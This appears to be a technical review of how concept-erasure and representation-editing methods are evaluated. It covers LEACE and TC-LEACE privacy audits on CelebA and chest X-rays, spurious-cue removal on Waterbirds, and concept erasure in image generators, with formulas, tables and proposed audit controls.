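The cancellation also makes the task harder. In the table, smiling faces are still 2 above non-smiling faces with the same cheekbones. But a smiling face with high cheekbones is only 1 above a non-smiling face without them, while a smiling face without high cheekbones is 3 above a non-smiling face with them. Erasure shrank the gap for pairs that follow the association and widened it for pairs that go against it.

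He and colleagues turn this into a formula for AUC. Let Δ be the separation between task labels in standard deviations, and Φ(x) the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Then

AUC for pairs that follow the association = Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

AUC for pairs that go against it = Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2)

With Δ = 2 and β = 0.5, the AUC would be Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 for every pair if erasure caused no shift. With the shift, it falls to Φ(1/√2) = 0.76 for pairs that follow the association and rises to Φ(3/√2) = 0.98 for pairs that go against it. The gain can't make up for the loss, because pairs that follow the association are always more common. In the example, they make up 56% of all comparisons between a smiling and a non-smiling face, while pairs that go against it make up 6%, and the overall AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.83.

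This version of the formula assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups, that the task is equally easy with and without the attribute, and that erasure leaves the separation within each attribute group unchanged. A longer version allows the separations to differ. A tester can calculate either version from the original representations before erasing anything.

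### Two other erasers

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLINCE, an eraser meant to protect task information. To achieve linear guardedness, an eraser must delete a particular direction, but it has some freedom in where it moves the vectors. LEACE moves them as little as possible, while SPLINCE keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged, even if that means moving the vectors further.

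In the example, SPLINCE keeps the same remaining number as LEACE but rescales it, so that smiling and non-smiling faces again differ by 2 on average in the first number. Any noise grows by the same factor, so the faces stay in the same order. A classifier already trained on data with the old gap might benefit from the rescaling. A linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions after either eraser, and in the X-ray experiments retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 in AUC. Because SPLINCE preserves the linear task signal by design, it must also leave conditional leakage whenever the task and the attribute are associated.

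He and colleagues instead change what the eraser removes. Their task-conditional version, TC-LEACE, has the same form as LEACE, but P projects onto the span of the rescaled c₀ and c₁, the two within-label covariances. It therefore deletes up to two directions and leaves the part of the attribute's association with the features that comes from the label. In the example, both covariances point along (0, 1), so TC-LEACE deletes the second number. Smiling and non-smiling faces stay fully separated, and cheekbones can no longer be read within either group.

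TC-LEACE does not provide guardedness over the whole population. Faces with high cheekbones still have a higher first number on average, because more of them smile. Fitting TC-LEACE also requires both labels for every image, and enough images in all four label combinations to estimate a direction within each label. Once fitted, it is a single map that anyone can apply to new images without knowing their labels.

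Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) had already used a different method to erase within labels in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They fit a separate LEACE map for each task label, refit the maps every five epochs while the encoder trains, and choose the map for a new input by its predicted label. The method therefore suits only someone who is training an encoder anyway, rather than working with a finished one.

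### The CelebA study

A single pair of attributes has only one value of β, so He and colleagues needed many pairs to measure how the loss in task performance and the leakage change with the association. Preferably, the pairs would share the same images and encoders so that little else varied. CelebA's 40 attributes provided enough such pairs, although some of the labels are subjective and few of the attributes are sensitive in themselves.

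The researchers set aside 20% of the people in CelebA for exploration and didn't use the other 80% (8,142 people, 161,840 images) until they had fixed their hypotheses and tests. They chose 100 pairs of attributes from the 34 that appeared in at least 5% of the exploration images. They kept the 85 pairs for which every test set had at least 100 images in each combination of task label and attribute. |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684 and was highest for smiling and high cheekbones, but it was below 0.11 for two thirds of the pairs.

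The audit covered the image encoders CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, the last of which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The attackers were classifiers, either logistic regression or a small neural network, trained to recover the attribute from erased vectors. All photographs of a person went to the same side of each split, so that an attacker couldn't score well by recognising people it had seen before. The eraser and the attackers also trained on different people.

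| Test after LEACE | Average AUC, range over the four encoders |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the images used to fit LEACE | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear attacker on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Nonlinear attacker on new people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Better of the two attackers, given the task label and scored within labels | 0.860–0.900 |

The last row confirmed the first hypothesis, that leakage within task labels would exceed the noise level. LEACE left 91.5–97.3% of the original conditional leakage. This is only weak support for the theorem, because most of the leakage is nonlinear, which linear erasers aren't designed to remove, and would have been there even if none of the attributes had been associated. The linear attackers provide a better test. With CLIP, a linear attacker given the task label reached 0.579 within labels on average and 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest association.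 Most of the rise fits the theorem, but the figures also include some error from fitting LEACE on a finite sample.

The second hypothesis was that attacks scored over the whole population would increasingly overstate conditional leakage as the correlation between the attribute and the task grew. They did, but the average difference was only 0.003. For most of the CelebA pairs, an ordinary held-out attack with a nonlinear classifier would have led a tester to nearly the same conclusion.

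Across the 85 pairs, LEACE lowered the AUC of linear task classifiers by 0.011 to 0.014 through comparisons between faces that differed in the attribute. The formula predicted this drop very well from the original representations, with an average error of 0.0027 to 0.0033, and explained 92–96% of the variation between pairs. A regression on |β| alone explained only 41–53%. A second prediction explained 97–99%, but it uses measurements taken after erasure, so it can only check the reasoning and can't serve as a forecast.

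Nonlinear task classifiers lost only 0.0006 to 0.0017, far less than the formula predicts. Someone who receives LEACE-erased vectors can therefore avoid most of the loss by training a small neural network, but an attacker can get around most of the protection the same way.

He and colleagues predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce this damage across all 85 pairs, but this hypothesis failed its significance test. TC-LEACE did reduce the damage for every encoder, by 0.0065 to 0.0071, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.039. Correcting for twelve tests raised the p-values to between 0.056 and 0.109, above the researchers' preset limit of 0.05. Their plan also had a flaw that left only 356 of 1,000 bootstrap samples usable for this test.

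The failure seems to come mainly from the choice of pairs. In the third of pairs with the strongest association between attribute and task, TC-LEACE prevented about two thirds of the loss in task performance. In the third with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one and has almost no association to preserve. The researchers had planned the test for all pairs together, so the result for strong associations should be tested again on new data.

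### Chest X-rays

CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, provided a check outside CelebA with an attribute that patients might want to keep private. The task is to detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The attribute is a chest tube, which doctors often insert to drain the air, so its presence reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show pneumothorax, which gives β ≈ 0.77. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can predict the tube with an AUC of 0.886.

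The table gives AUCs for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. Each row shows the better result from a linear and a nonlinear attacker, unless the row names the attacker type.

| Measure | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
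| Tube within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within diagnoses, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

A common way to audit an eraser is to compare an attack's AUC with the AUC from the task label alone. An attack that scores above the label-only level proves conditional leakage, but a lower score doesn't rule it out. After LEACE, the attack reaches 0.804, below the label-only 0.886, so the release passes. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still detects the tube with an AUC of 0.771. The overall AUC falls below the label-only level despite this leakage because it depends mostly on comparisons between images with different diagnoses, which erasure has made hard to rank.

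Eid and colleagues relied on this kind of comparison for CelebA, with smiling as the task and "male" as the attribute. Their attacker was right 54.8% of the time, below the 58.0% achievable from the task label alone, and they concluded that the vectors reveal no more than the task prediction does. But about 58% of CelebA faces aren't labelled "male", so always answering "not male" would do about as well as using the label. Because their attacker did worse than a constant answer, its accuracy is a poor guide to what a better attacker could find. The vectors may still be safe, since the method erases within labels, but this comparison doesn't show that they are.

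TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the loss that LEACE caused in linear diagnosis, with about the same overall conditional leakage. The predicted loss for comparisons between patients with and without a tube was 0.146, reasonably close to the measured 0.128. Most of the loss came from patients who already had a tube, whose pneumothorax became harder to detect than that of untreated patients.

In the last row of the table, LEACE did slightly better than TC-LEACE, even though TC-LEACE is meant to remove linear leakage within labels. This is probably because only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax were available to estimate one of TC-LEACE's two directions. When the researchers fitted both erasers on the images to be released, the linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, as the theorem predicts. They ran that comparison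 after seeing the main results. They had also used the X-rays in earlier exploration, unlike the sealed part of CelebA, so the X-ray results are less independent than the CelebA ones.

They also tested a method designed for chest X-ray representations, which subtracts the effect of the protected attribute from each image that has it. Within diagnoses, the neural network attacker's AUC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original vectors, depending on the encoder. The subtracted vector includes the part of the attribute's effect that comes through the diagnosis, so subtracting it probably adds a new detectable signal to every image with a tube.

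### What a text version would need

Researchers usually test erasure on text with one task and one attribute per dataset. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) use the same three pairs of task and attribute: profession and gender in short biographies, sentiment and race in tweets, and mentions of other users and race in tweets. Three pairs are too few to show how the harm to the task depends on its correlation with the attribute, and the race labels are guesses based on dialect.

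There are already signs of the same conflict in text. *LEACE* reports how much more often a classifier recognised a profession for one gender than for the other. Erasing gender from BERT representations of the biographies reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158. Gender was linearly guarded over all the biographies in both cases, but this evidently didn't determine the size of the gap within professions.

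Akbari and colleagues came closer to varying β. They resampled the tweets so that, at one setting, 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Their nonlinear eraser lost more sentiment accuracy as the skew increased. They attribute this to biased estimates from skewed samples, but the theorem suggests another cause, since a stronger association leaves less task information separate from the attribute. Simai and colleagues' eraser keeps more profession accuracy than Akbari and colleagues' at similar levels of gender leakage, but they acknowledge the same limit. Their guarantee assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping.

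A proper text version would need documents that each have dozens of reliable yes-or-no labels and a known author, so that the data can be split without any author appearing on both sides. By the rule He and colleagues used on CelebA, with five test sets, each pair of attributes would need at least 500 documents in its rarest combination. A language model could supply the labels cheaply, but if it tended to infer one attribute from another, the labels would contain associations that aren't in the text. Resampling one well-labelled pair to several values of β would be easier, but it wouldn't show whether the result holds for other attributes. The proof also covers only yes-or-no labels, so a tester studying professions would have to start with questions such as "nurse or not".

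### An audit procedure

For a yes-or-no task and attribute, an audit could run as follows:

1. Count the examples in all four combinations of task label and attribute. Calculate β and the label-only AUC, ½ + |β|/2.
2. Decide whether recipients may infer what the task label implies. If they may and the association is strong, erase within labels. If they may not, erase over the whole population and expect to lose task accuracy.
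3. Forecast the cost for linear classifiers. Measure the task AUC on the original vectors separately for examples with and without the attribute, convert each to a separation with Δ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC), and apply the formula.
4. Fit the eraser, train the attackers and run the final test on different people, patients or authors.
5. Give a linear and a nonlinear attacker the true task label, and report their AUC within each label separately. An average can hide a small group in which the attribute is easy to read.
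6. Repeat the attack with the attribute shuffled within labels in the attacker's training data, to see how far above 0.5 chance alone can take it. With the chest X-rays, the researchers had to allow for 0.58.
7. Measure task accuracy with a linear and a nonlinear classifier, and check whether the loss falls mainly on one group, as it did on the patients with chest tubes.

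## Testing whether an edit repairs a classifier that relies on the wrong cue

Researchers most often use Waterbirds and CelebA for a more practical test than the audits described so far. They take a classifier that relies on the wrong cue, such as the background behind a bird, remove that cue from its representations, and check whether worst-group accuracy rises. The test needs no attacker and no counterfactual pairs, only group labels. It usually goes like this:

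1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each combination of label and cue, for example on waterbirds in front of land.
2. Use training images to find the direction or features that stand for the cue.
3. Choose the layer, the number of features and other settings on validation images.
4. Remove the cue from the representation of every test image, including those where it helps, and run the same classifier again.
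5. Compare all four groups before and after.

A classifier can do well on average but very poorly on one group, as in the "Before" column below. The "Before" figures for birds on land come from two of the studies in this section, and those for birds on water are invented.

| Group | Test images | Before | After moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2,255 | 98% | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 2,255 | 80% | 67% |
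| Waterbird on water | 642 | 93% | 97% |
| Waterbird on land | 642 | 48% | 64% |
| All test images | 5,794 | 85% | 81% |

This classifier gets 85% of the test images right, and would get 96% right if the four groups were as common in the test set as they are in the training set. It gets slightly less than half of the images of waterbirds in front of land right.

For the last column, the tester removed nothing and only lowered the classifier's threshold for answering "waterbird", by 0.41 standard deviations. Worst-group accuracy rises by 16 points, although the background affects the score exactly as much as before. The figures assume that the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread.

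### Five ways to remove the cue

Two of the methods edit only CLIP's final vector. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrite the vector as a weighted sum of 5 to 20 words and short phrases from a vocabulary of 15,000. To remove a concept, they set its weight to zero. For Waterbirds, they hand-picked words for land backgrounds, such as "forest" and "bamboo".

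In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) get their concepts from the CLIP vectors themselves. They find the 50 main axes along which the vectors vary, then rotate the axes so that each image has large values on only a few. They match each axis to written descriptions of birds and backgrounds, and delete an axis if its best-matching descriptions share a background but name different birds.

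The other three methods work inside a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) train autoencoders with 49,152 features on each of CLIP's 12 layers. They select the features that are more active on training images with the cue than on those without it by at least some threshold, and set them to zero one layer at a time. They choose the threshold on validation images by one of two rules. Under the strict rule, they look for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they let the other groups lose up to 4% if the worst group gains.

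In *No Training Wheels*, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025) subtract the average representation of a class's rare group (such as landbirds on water) from that of its common group (landbirds on land), then project out this mean difference. One version takes the direction from a single layer and removes it everywhere in the network. The other removes a separate direction at each layer and position.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features at one layer help predict what the network computes at that layer and all later ones, so the researchers can trace which features influence which in a graph they call a concept circuit. They extract one circuit from training images with land backgrounds and another from those with water backgrounds. They treat every feature that appears in only one circuit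 as background and replace its activation with the feature's average.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent before and after each edit. All the CLIP experiments use ViT-B/32. "Zero-shot" means that CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written class names, such as "a landbird", instead of using a trained classifier.

| Method | Classifier | Where the edit applies | Groups scored | Waterbirds | CelebA |
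|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | CLIP, trained linear | Final vector | Two | 48 → 60 | – |
| Rotated axes | CLIP, zero-shot | Final vector | All | 38.1 → 60.7 | 74.2 → 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder, strict rule | CLIP, zero-shot | Layer 2 (birds), 7 or 8 (faces) | All | 22.4 → 24.6 | 77.8 → 81.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder, relaxed rule | CLIP, zero-shot | Layer 5 (birds), 9 (faces) | All | 22.4 → 36.6 | 77.8 → 86.7 |
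| Mean difference from one layer | Fine-tuned transformer | All layers | All | 62.5 → 76.5 | 47.8 → 64.8 |
| Mean difference from each layer | Fine-tuned transformer | All layers | All | 62.5 → 84.0 | 47.8 → 62.2 |
| Concept circuits | CLIP, trained linear | Several layers | Two | 48 → 71 | – |

### The sparse autoencoder results up close

Some of these gains come from very few photographs. The percentages that Joseph and colleagues report for Waterbirds fit a worst group of 642 images, so the strict rule raised the number of correct answers from 144 to 158. Their CelebA figures fit a worst group of 180, the number of blond men in the test set, where correct answers rose from 140 to 146. The CelebA gain is at least consistent, since removing features helped at all 12 layers, by two to six photographs each. On Waterbirds, six of the 12 layers showed no change.

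The feature selection may explain the weak result on Waterbirds. Features were chosen by comparing all training images with water against all those with land, which mixes the bird with the background, as it did for the mean difference. The cue was also described as the water background, so the edit removes features that are more active on water, and a waterbird in front of a forest has few of those.

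The method did better against misleading words written on photographs. Features were selected by comparing ImageNet photographs with copies that differed only by an added word. Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on one test set and by four and six points on the other two. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 points.

Joseph and colleagues also measured how many features can steer CLIP. They set one feature at a time to an extreme value and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Their score is based on the squared changes, so it is close to 1 when a feature moves all the probability to one word and about 1/n when the feature spreads the probability evenly over n words. They count a feature as steerable if it scores above 0.10, which roughly means it favours fewer than ten words. In the deeper layers, 10–15% of features scored above this threshold, including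 1,322 of the 12,000 they sampled from the last layer.

Single neurons passed at a similar rate, but a layer has only 768 of them. A sample of a quarter of the features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a sample of a quarter of the neurons gave access to about 50.

This finding concerns turning features up, and it provides little evidence about which features to remove to repair a classifier. The last layer has many steerable features, but removing features there did not help the Waterbirds classifier.

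### Why the numbers don't form a ranking

The starting points range from 22% to 62% on nominally the same dataset because the classifiers differ. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their network on Waterbirds, so it could have learned the false link between bird and background from that dataset. Zero-shot CLIP never trained on it. CLIP's poor worst-group accuracy may come partly from the background and partly from the class names, since people don't often write "landbird" in photo captions, and editing the background can't fix a problem with the class names.

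The CelebA column mixes three tasks. Joseph and colleagues predict gender and treat blond hair as the misleading cue. Gupta and colleagues predict blond hair and treat gender as the cue. Zhao and colleagues predict hair colour with eyeglasses as the cue. Their worst group started at 74%, so eyeglasses may not have misled CLIP much.

Bhalla and colleagues and Chen and colleagues score only the birds on land, so their results don't show how much a moved threshold would lower accuracy on landbirds on water. SpLiCE lowered accuracy on landbirds on land from 98% to 97% and raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 60%. Under the assumptions of the first table, a threshold shift with the same one-point loss would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land to only about 55%. Concept circuits lowered accuracy on landbirds on land by three points and reached 71% on waterbirds on land, where a shift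 with the same loss would give 64%. Both methods seem to do more than move the threshold, but these estimates are rough because the researchers rounded their accuracies to whole percentages. Scoring the birds on water as well would settle whether the methods do more.

A control experiment by Chen and colleagues makes this concern more plausible. When they removed the same number of randomly chosen active features, accuracy rose to 100% on landbirds and fell to 22% on waterbirds. Removing features can therefore considerably shift the classifier's overall bias toward one answer, even when the removal doesn't target the background.

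It is also unclear which images Zhao and colleagues scored. They list 19,962 images for CelebA, the size of its test set, but 4,795 for Waterbirds, the size of its training set. If they scored the Waterbirds training images, their worst group must be one in which the background matches the bird. The mismatched groups have 56 images (waterbirds on land) and 184 images (landbirds on water), and no whole number out of 56 or 184 gives 38.1%. In that case, the 22.6-point gain would need a different explanation.

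The methods also need different amounts of labelling. SpLiCE needs someone to recognise the relevant words, and the rotated axes need written descriptions. The other three need a background label for each training image, and Joseph and colleagues also use each group's accuracy on the validation images. Needing these labels makes it harder to justify an edit as the easier option, since anyone with group labels can use them to retrain the classifier.

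Finally, some researchers change the dataset. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, build a CelebA training set with 5,000 blond women and 5,000 non-blond men, but only 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women. They wanted two rare groups instead of one, a smaller dataset and a more visible effect. A linear classifier on a large version of CLIP classified 50% of the worst group correctly, and their method, which adjusts training vectors and refits the classifier, raised this to 81%. Strengthening the correlation is a reasonable way to study a method, but it leaves more room for improvement, so this 31-point gain isn't comparable to a gain on the original dataset. The altered test set also has only 100 images per group.

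### Controls to ask for

Methods that rewrite a vector as a list of concepts lose some information before they remove any concept. Zhao and colleagues check for this by testing rewriting alone. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 39.0%, so nearly all the gain came from the removal. On CelebA, rewriting alone reached 74.9% and removal added 0.2 points. Rewriting alone can change accuracy much more. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues passed CLIP's vectors through sparse autoencoders without editing any feature. On one dataset of small photographs, accuracy fell from 57% to between 31% and 39%, depending on the version. On another dataset, one version raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

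**Random removal.** The randomly chosen features should be about as active as the features the edit removes, as in the control by Chen and colleagues. If a method removes a single direction, a purely random direction is too weak a control, because in a 768-dimensional space it is nearly perpendicular to almost every other direction and deleting it changes very little. The direction for an unrelated concept, or one computed from shuffled labels, is a better control.

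An edit should beat a baseline that leaves the representation alone and only moves the classifier's threshold. The tester picks the threshold that gives the best worst-group accuracy on validation images.

**Plain projection.** Gupta and colleagues show how well the mean difference can work when the images compared belong to the same class. Joseph and colleagues compare their features with single neurons, and Chen and colleagues compare theirs with SpLiCE and two sparse autoencoders. Neither comparison includes plain projection on the same classifier, so we don't know whether the more elaborate methods improve on it. In the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues, more elaborate methods often did no better than plain projection.

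DFR, introduced earlier, retrains the last layer on validation images balanced across groups. Yazdan Parast and colleagues list its results for a ResNet-50, an older kind of image classifier. Worst-group accuracy was 92.3% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 74.6% and 30.6% after ordinary training. No edit in the table above reaches 92.3% on Waterbirds. But those edits were tested on other networks, so a fair comparison would retrain the last layer of the classifier the tester wants to edit.

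**Selection on separate data.** Gupta and colleagues' 84.0% on Waterbirds is the best test-set result among four variants, and the others reached 76–78%. The best variant removes a separate direction at each layer. On UTKFace, a set of faces where age is the misleading cue for gender, this approach lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to 51% or less, while the single-layer version raised it to as much as 79.7%.

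Choosing settings on validation images is better, but a tester who tries many settings can still pick one that did well by chance. Waterbirds has only 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, so each image changes accuracy on that group by 0.75 percentage points. Joseph and colleagues searched over thresholds at 12 layers with several autoencoders and reported the best autoencoder for each layer. The gain on CelebA was six photographs, and some of it could easily be luck.

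It also helps to check that the reported accuracies are possible. Gupta and colleagues report the same accuracies before steering for the language dataset MultiNLI as for CelebA, which looks like a copying error. After one of the edits, they report 77.67% for the worst group and 72.99% on average, which is impossible because the worst group's accuracy can't exceed the average. Those rows are therefore unreliable.

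### What a rise says about removal

Suppose a linear classifier computes the score w·h + b, and changing the background from land to water moves the representation by g. The same bird's score then changes by w·g. There are at least three ways to help waterbirds in front of land:

- Shrink g, which is what removing the concept means.
- Change w until it is nearly perpendicular to g.
- Change b, which moves the threshold and leaves the effect of the background as it was.

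DFR uses the second approach. It leaves the representations unchanged, so a probe can detect the background as easily as before, but worst-group accuracy still rises to 92.3%. A classifier can therefore stop relying on a concept that remains fully present in its representations.

An edit can have much the same effect. If it deletes the one direction the classifier uses to detect the background, w·g falls to zero even if the background is also visible along other directions. This repairs the existing classifier, which may be enough for its owner. But a new classifier trained on the edited vectors, using data with the same false correlation, may learn the background again from the remaining directions.

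A complete removal can also be mistaken for a failed one, because worst-group accuracy may stay low if the old classifier's threshold no longer suits the edited vectors or if the encoder can't tell the birds apart without the background. Refitting the last layer on a balanced set of edited vectors helps to separate these cases. If accuracy recovers, the edited vectors still distinguish the birds, and the old classifier was the problem.

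Bhalla and colleagues come closer to testing removal itself with an experiment on CelebA. They removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from SpLiCE's list of words and checked whether a classifier could still detect glasses. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 88% to 69% on glasses, but only from 97% to 96% on gender. With a trained linear classifier, accuracy fell from 88% to 59% on glasses and from 89% to 85% on gender. The edit therefore mainly affected the intended concept. But the experiment doesn't show that the information was gone, because they intervened on existing classifiers and didn't train a new one to detect glasses from the remaining words.

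Two additions to the usual Waterbirds test would make its results easier to interpret. The first is to paste each test bird onto both a land and a water background, and count how often the classifier's answer differs between the two, both before and after the edit. This count directly measures reliance on the background, and reporting accuracy with it would prevent a shifted decision threshold from being mistaken for a repair. The second is to train a new probe to detect the background from the edited vectors, separately for landbirds and waterbirds. If the classifier's answers no longer change with the background but the probe can still detect it, the edit has repaired this classifier without removing the concept.

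## Testing edits to models that generate images or describe them

The tests so far were on edited models that output a label, which the tester could compare with a record. An edited image generator outputs a new picture, which has no record. If a tester steers a generator towards smiling faces, a person or another model has to judge whether each face is smiling. A vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words, raises the same problem, but the tester can often avoid it by choosing the question carefully.

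### Scoring edited faces and birds

Researchers usually score edits to images of faces and birds with a classifier trained on labelled photographs. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, add a small network to a trained image generator that detects concepts such as "smiling" in the generator's internal vector. A user can then flip a concept's value and have the network convert the result back into a vector, or search for a small change to the vector that makes the network detect the desired concept.

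To score an edit, the researchers take 5,000 pictures that lack the target concept, edit them, and use a separate classifier to measure the share that now show it, which they call steerability. With the generator StyleGAN2, flipping scored 40% on celebrity faces and 11% on CUB's birds, while searching scored 62% and 65%.

These scores should be compared with a baseline, such as a method that replaces each face with an unrelated one from the generator. If a share p of the generator's faces smile, this method would score p when the target is "smiling" and 1 − p when the target is "not smiling". The researchers average over both versions of every concept, so it would score 50%, more than flipping did. Flipping is meant to keep the rest of the face, but steerability doesn't measure whether it does. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that an edit could add a smile and also change the hair colour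 without affecting the score. A tester could catch some of these changes by training classifiers for all 40 CelebA attributes and counting how many attributes other than the target change.

Searching for a small change could also fool the classifier without visibly changing the image, as adversarial attacks do. The researchers therefore also had three people look through a mix of edited and unedited faces and pick out the ones that showed the concept. The table gives the percentage of edited faces that showed the target concept, based on about 100 images per concept and method. "Search only" is a version of the network that needs less compute but can't translate concepts back.

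| Edit | "Smiling": classifier | "Smiling": people | "Female": classifier | "Female": people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 65.9 | 77.3 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Searching | 76.6 | 78.7 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Search only | 77.4 | 77.4 | 26.9 | 19.9 |

The classifier's scores agree with people's judgments well enough to rule out the possibility that searching improves only the classifier's scores. But for smiles, searching beats flipping by 11 points when the classifier scores the edits and by one point when people do.

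In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) steer image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step. They make a coarse correction to the picture in the early steps. In the later steps, they add a direction, learned from labelled examples of the target, to the generator's representations. They compare this with TFG, an earlier method that follows a classifier's gradients at every step. On pairs of CelebA attributes, their method matched both gender and hair colour 83% of the time, against 75% for TFG, and both gender and age 96% of the time, against 82%. For blond men, who make up 1% of the training faces, it scored 68%, against 47% for TFG.

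The score for blond men depends heavily on the classifier used for scoring. Classifiers trained on CelebA in the ordinary way tend to associate blond hair with women, a fault that the edits in the previous section were meant to repair. A classifier with this fault would miss some of the blond men in the generated pictures. The steered pictures also scored high on the attributes but were the worst of the seven methods compared on a standard measure of distance from real faces, for both pairs of attributes.

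Wang and colleagues steered a generator trained on ImageNet towards four bird species, three of which are not in ImageNet. A classifier for 525 species recognised the right one in 14% of the pictures, compared with 2% for TFG. The rate was 28% for scarlet macaws and 3% for fairy terns. Many of the failures look like birds but not the right species. The score counts only exact matches, so it treats these failures the same as pictures with no bird.

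Rescoring the same pictures with other classifiers takes little work and is a useful check. Wang and colleagues did this for two sets of ordinary objects, and accuracy stayed between 96.5% and 97.2% on one and between 71.8% and 75.8% on the other. They didn't rescore the faces or birds, where the check matters more. Even close agreement wouldn't rule out an error that all the classifiers learned from the same photographs.

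### Erasing concepts from text-to-image models

Text-to-image models can draw far more than any set of attribute labels covers, so testers use scorers that accept any concept as text. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduce EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts for measuring what else a model loses when a concept is erased. For example, they ask for tigers and cheetahs after erasing "cat", and for paintings in the style of Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh. They tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, generated ten pictures for each of at least ten prompts per concept, and used CLIP to classify each picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the requested concept.

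| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Erased artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

The first row is essential for judging UCE's effect. CLIP failed to recognise 31% of the similar-artist pictures from the unedited model, so UCE doesn't account for all of the 39% that CLIP failed to recognise after the edit. Either the unedited model drew those 31% badly or CLIP misclassified them, and the score can't distinguish the two.

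UCE does the least damage but erases the least. After it erased an object, CLIP still recognised the object in 68% of pictures requested by a synonym, such as "kitten" for "cat". Receler erases most thoroughly but can do severe damage. In tests such as erasing "goldfish" and asking for guppies, recognition of the related concepts fell from 92% to 37%. Amara and colleagues also tried specifying which related concepts to keep. This reduced the damage, but the erased concept gradually reappeared.

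They also scored the images with Gemini, Google's vision-language model, which wrote questions about each prompt and answered them from the picture. For prompts without the erased concept, the average score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE, so UCE did the least damage by this measure, as it did by CLIP score. But when the questions asked only whether a visually similar object was present, AdvUnlearn did better than UCE (83.1 against 80.3). A total score can stay high even when the requested animal is missing, because the picture still gets credit for the rocks and sky around it.

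In *MOSAIC*, Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) erase two or three concepts from the same picture, such as Mario and a polar bear. Their benchmark has 28,000 prompts. Before accepting a prompt, they generated three pictures with the unedited model and had a vision-language model confirm that every target appeared in all three. This reduces the risk of crediting an eraser for removing something the generator wouldn't have drawn anyway. But a prompt that produces a concept 80% of the time still has a 51% chance of passing, and the unedited model will omit that concept from a fifth of new pictures. Mistakes by the vision-language model could let in more such prompts.

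On pairs of characters, the paper's method erased the targets in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for an earlier method, EraseAnything. EraseAnything had the best score for preserving everything else, which is expected of an edit that changes almost nothing. The average CLIP similarity between the pictures and the erased concepts was 0.233 for the paper's method and 0.267 for EraseAnything, a difference that is hard to interpret without the success rates.

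### Measuring the scorer's error

A tester can correct a score if people have labelled a sample of the pictures. Let s be the share of pictures with the concept in which the scorer detects it, and f the share of pictures without it in which the scorer reports it anyway. If the concept is really present in a share p of the pictures, the scorer will report

r = sp + f(1 − p)

so

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

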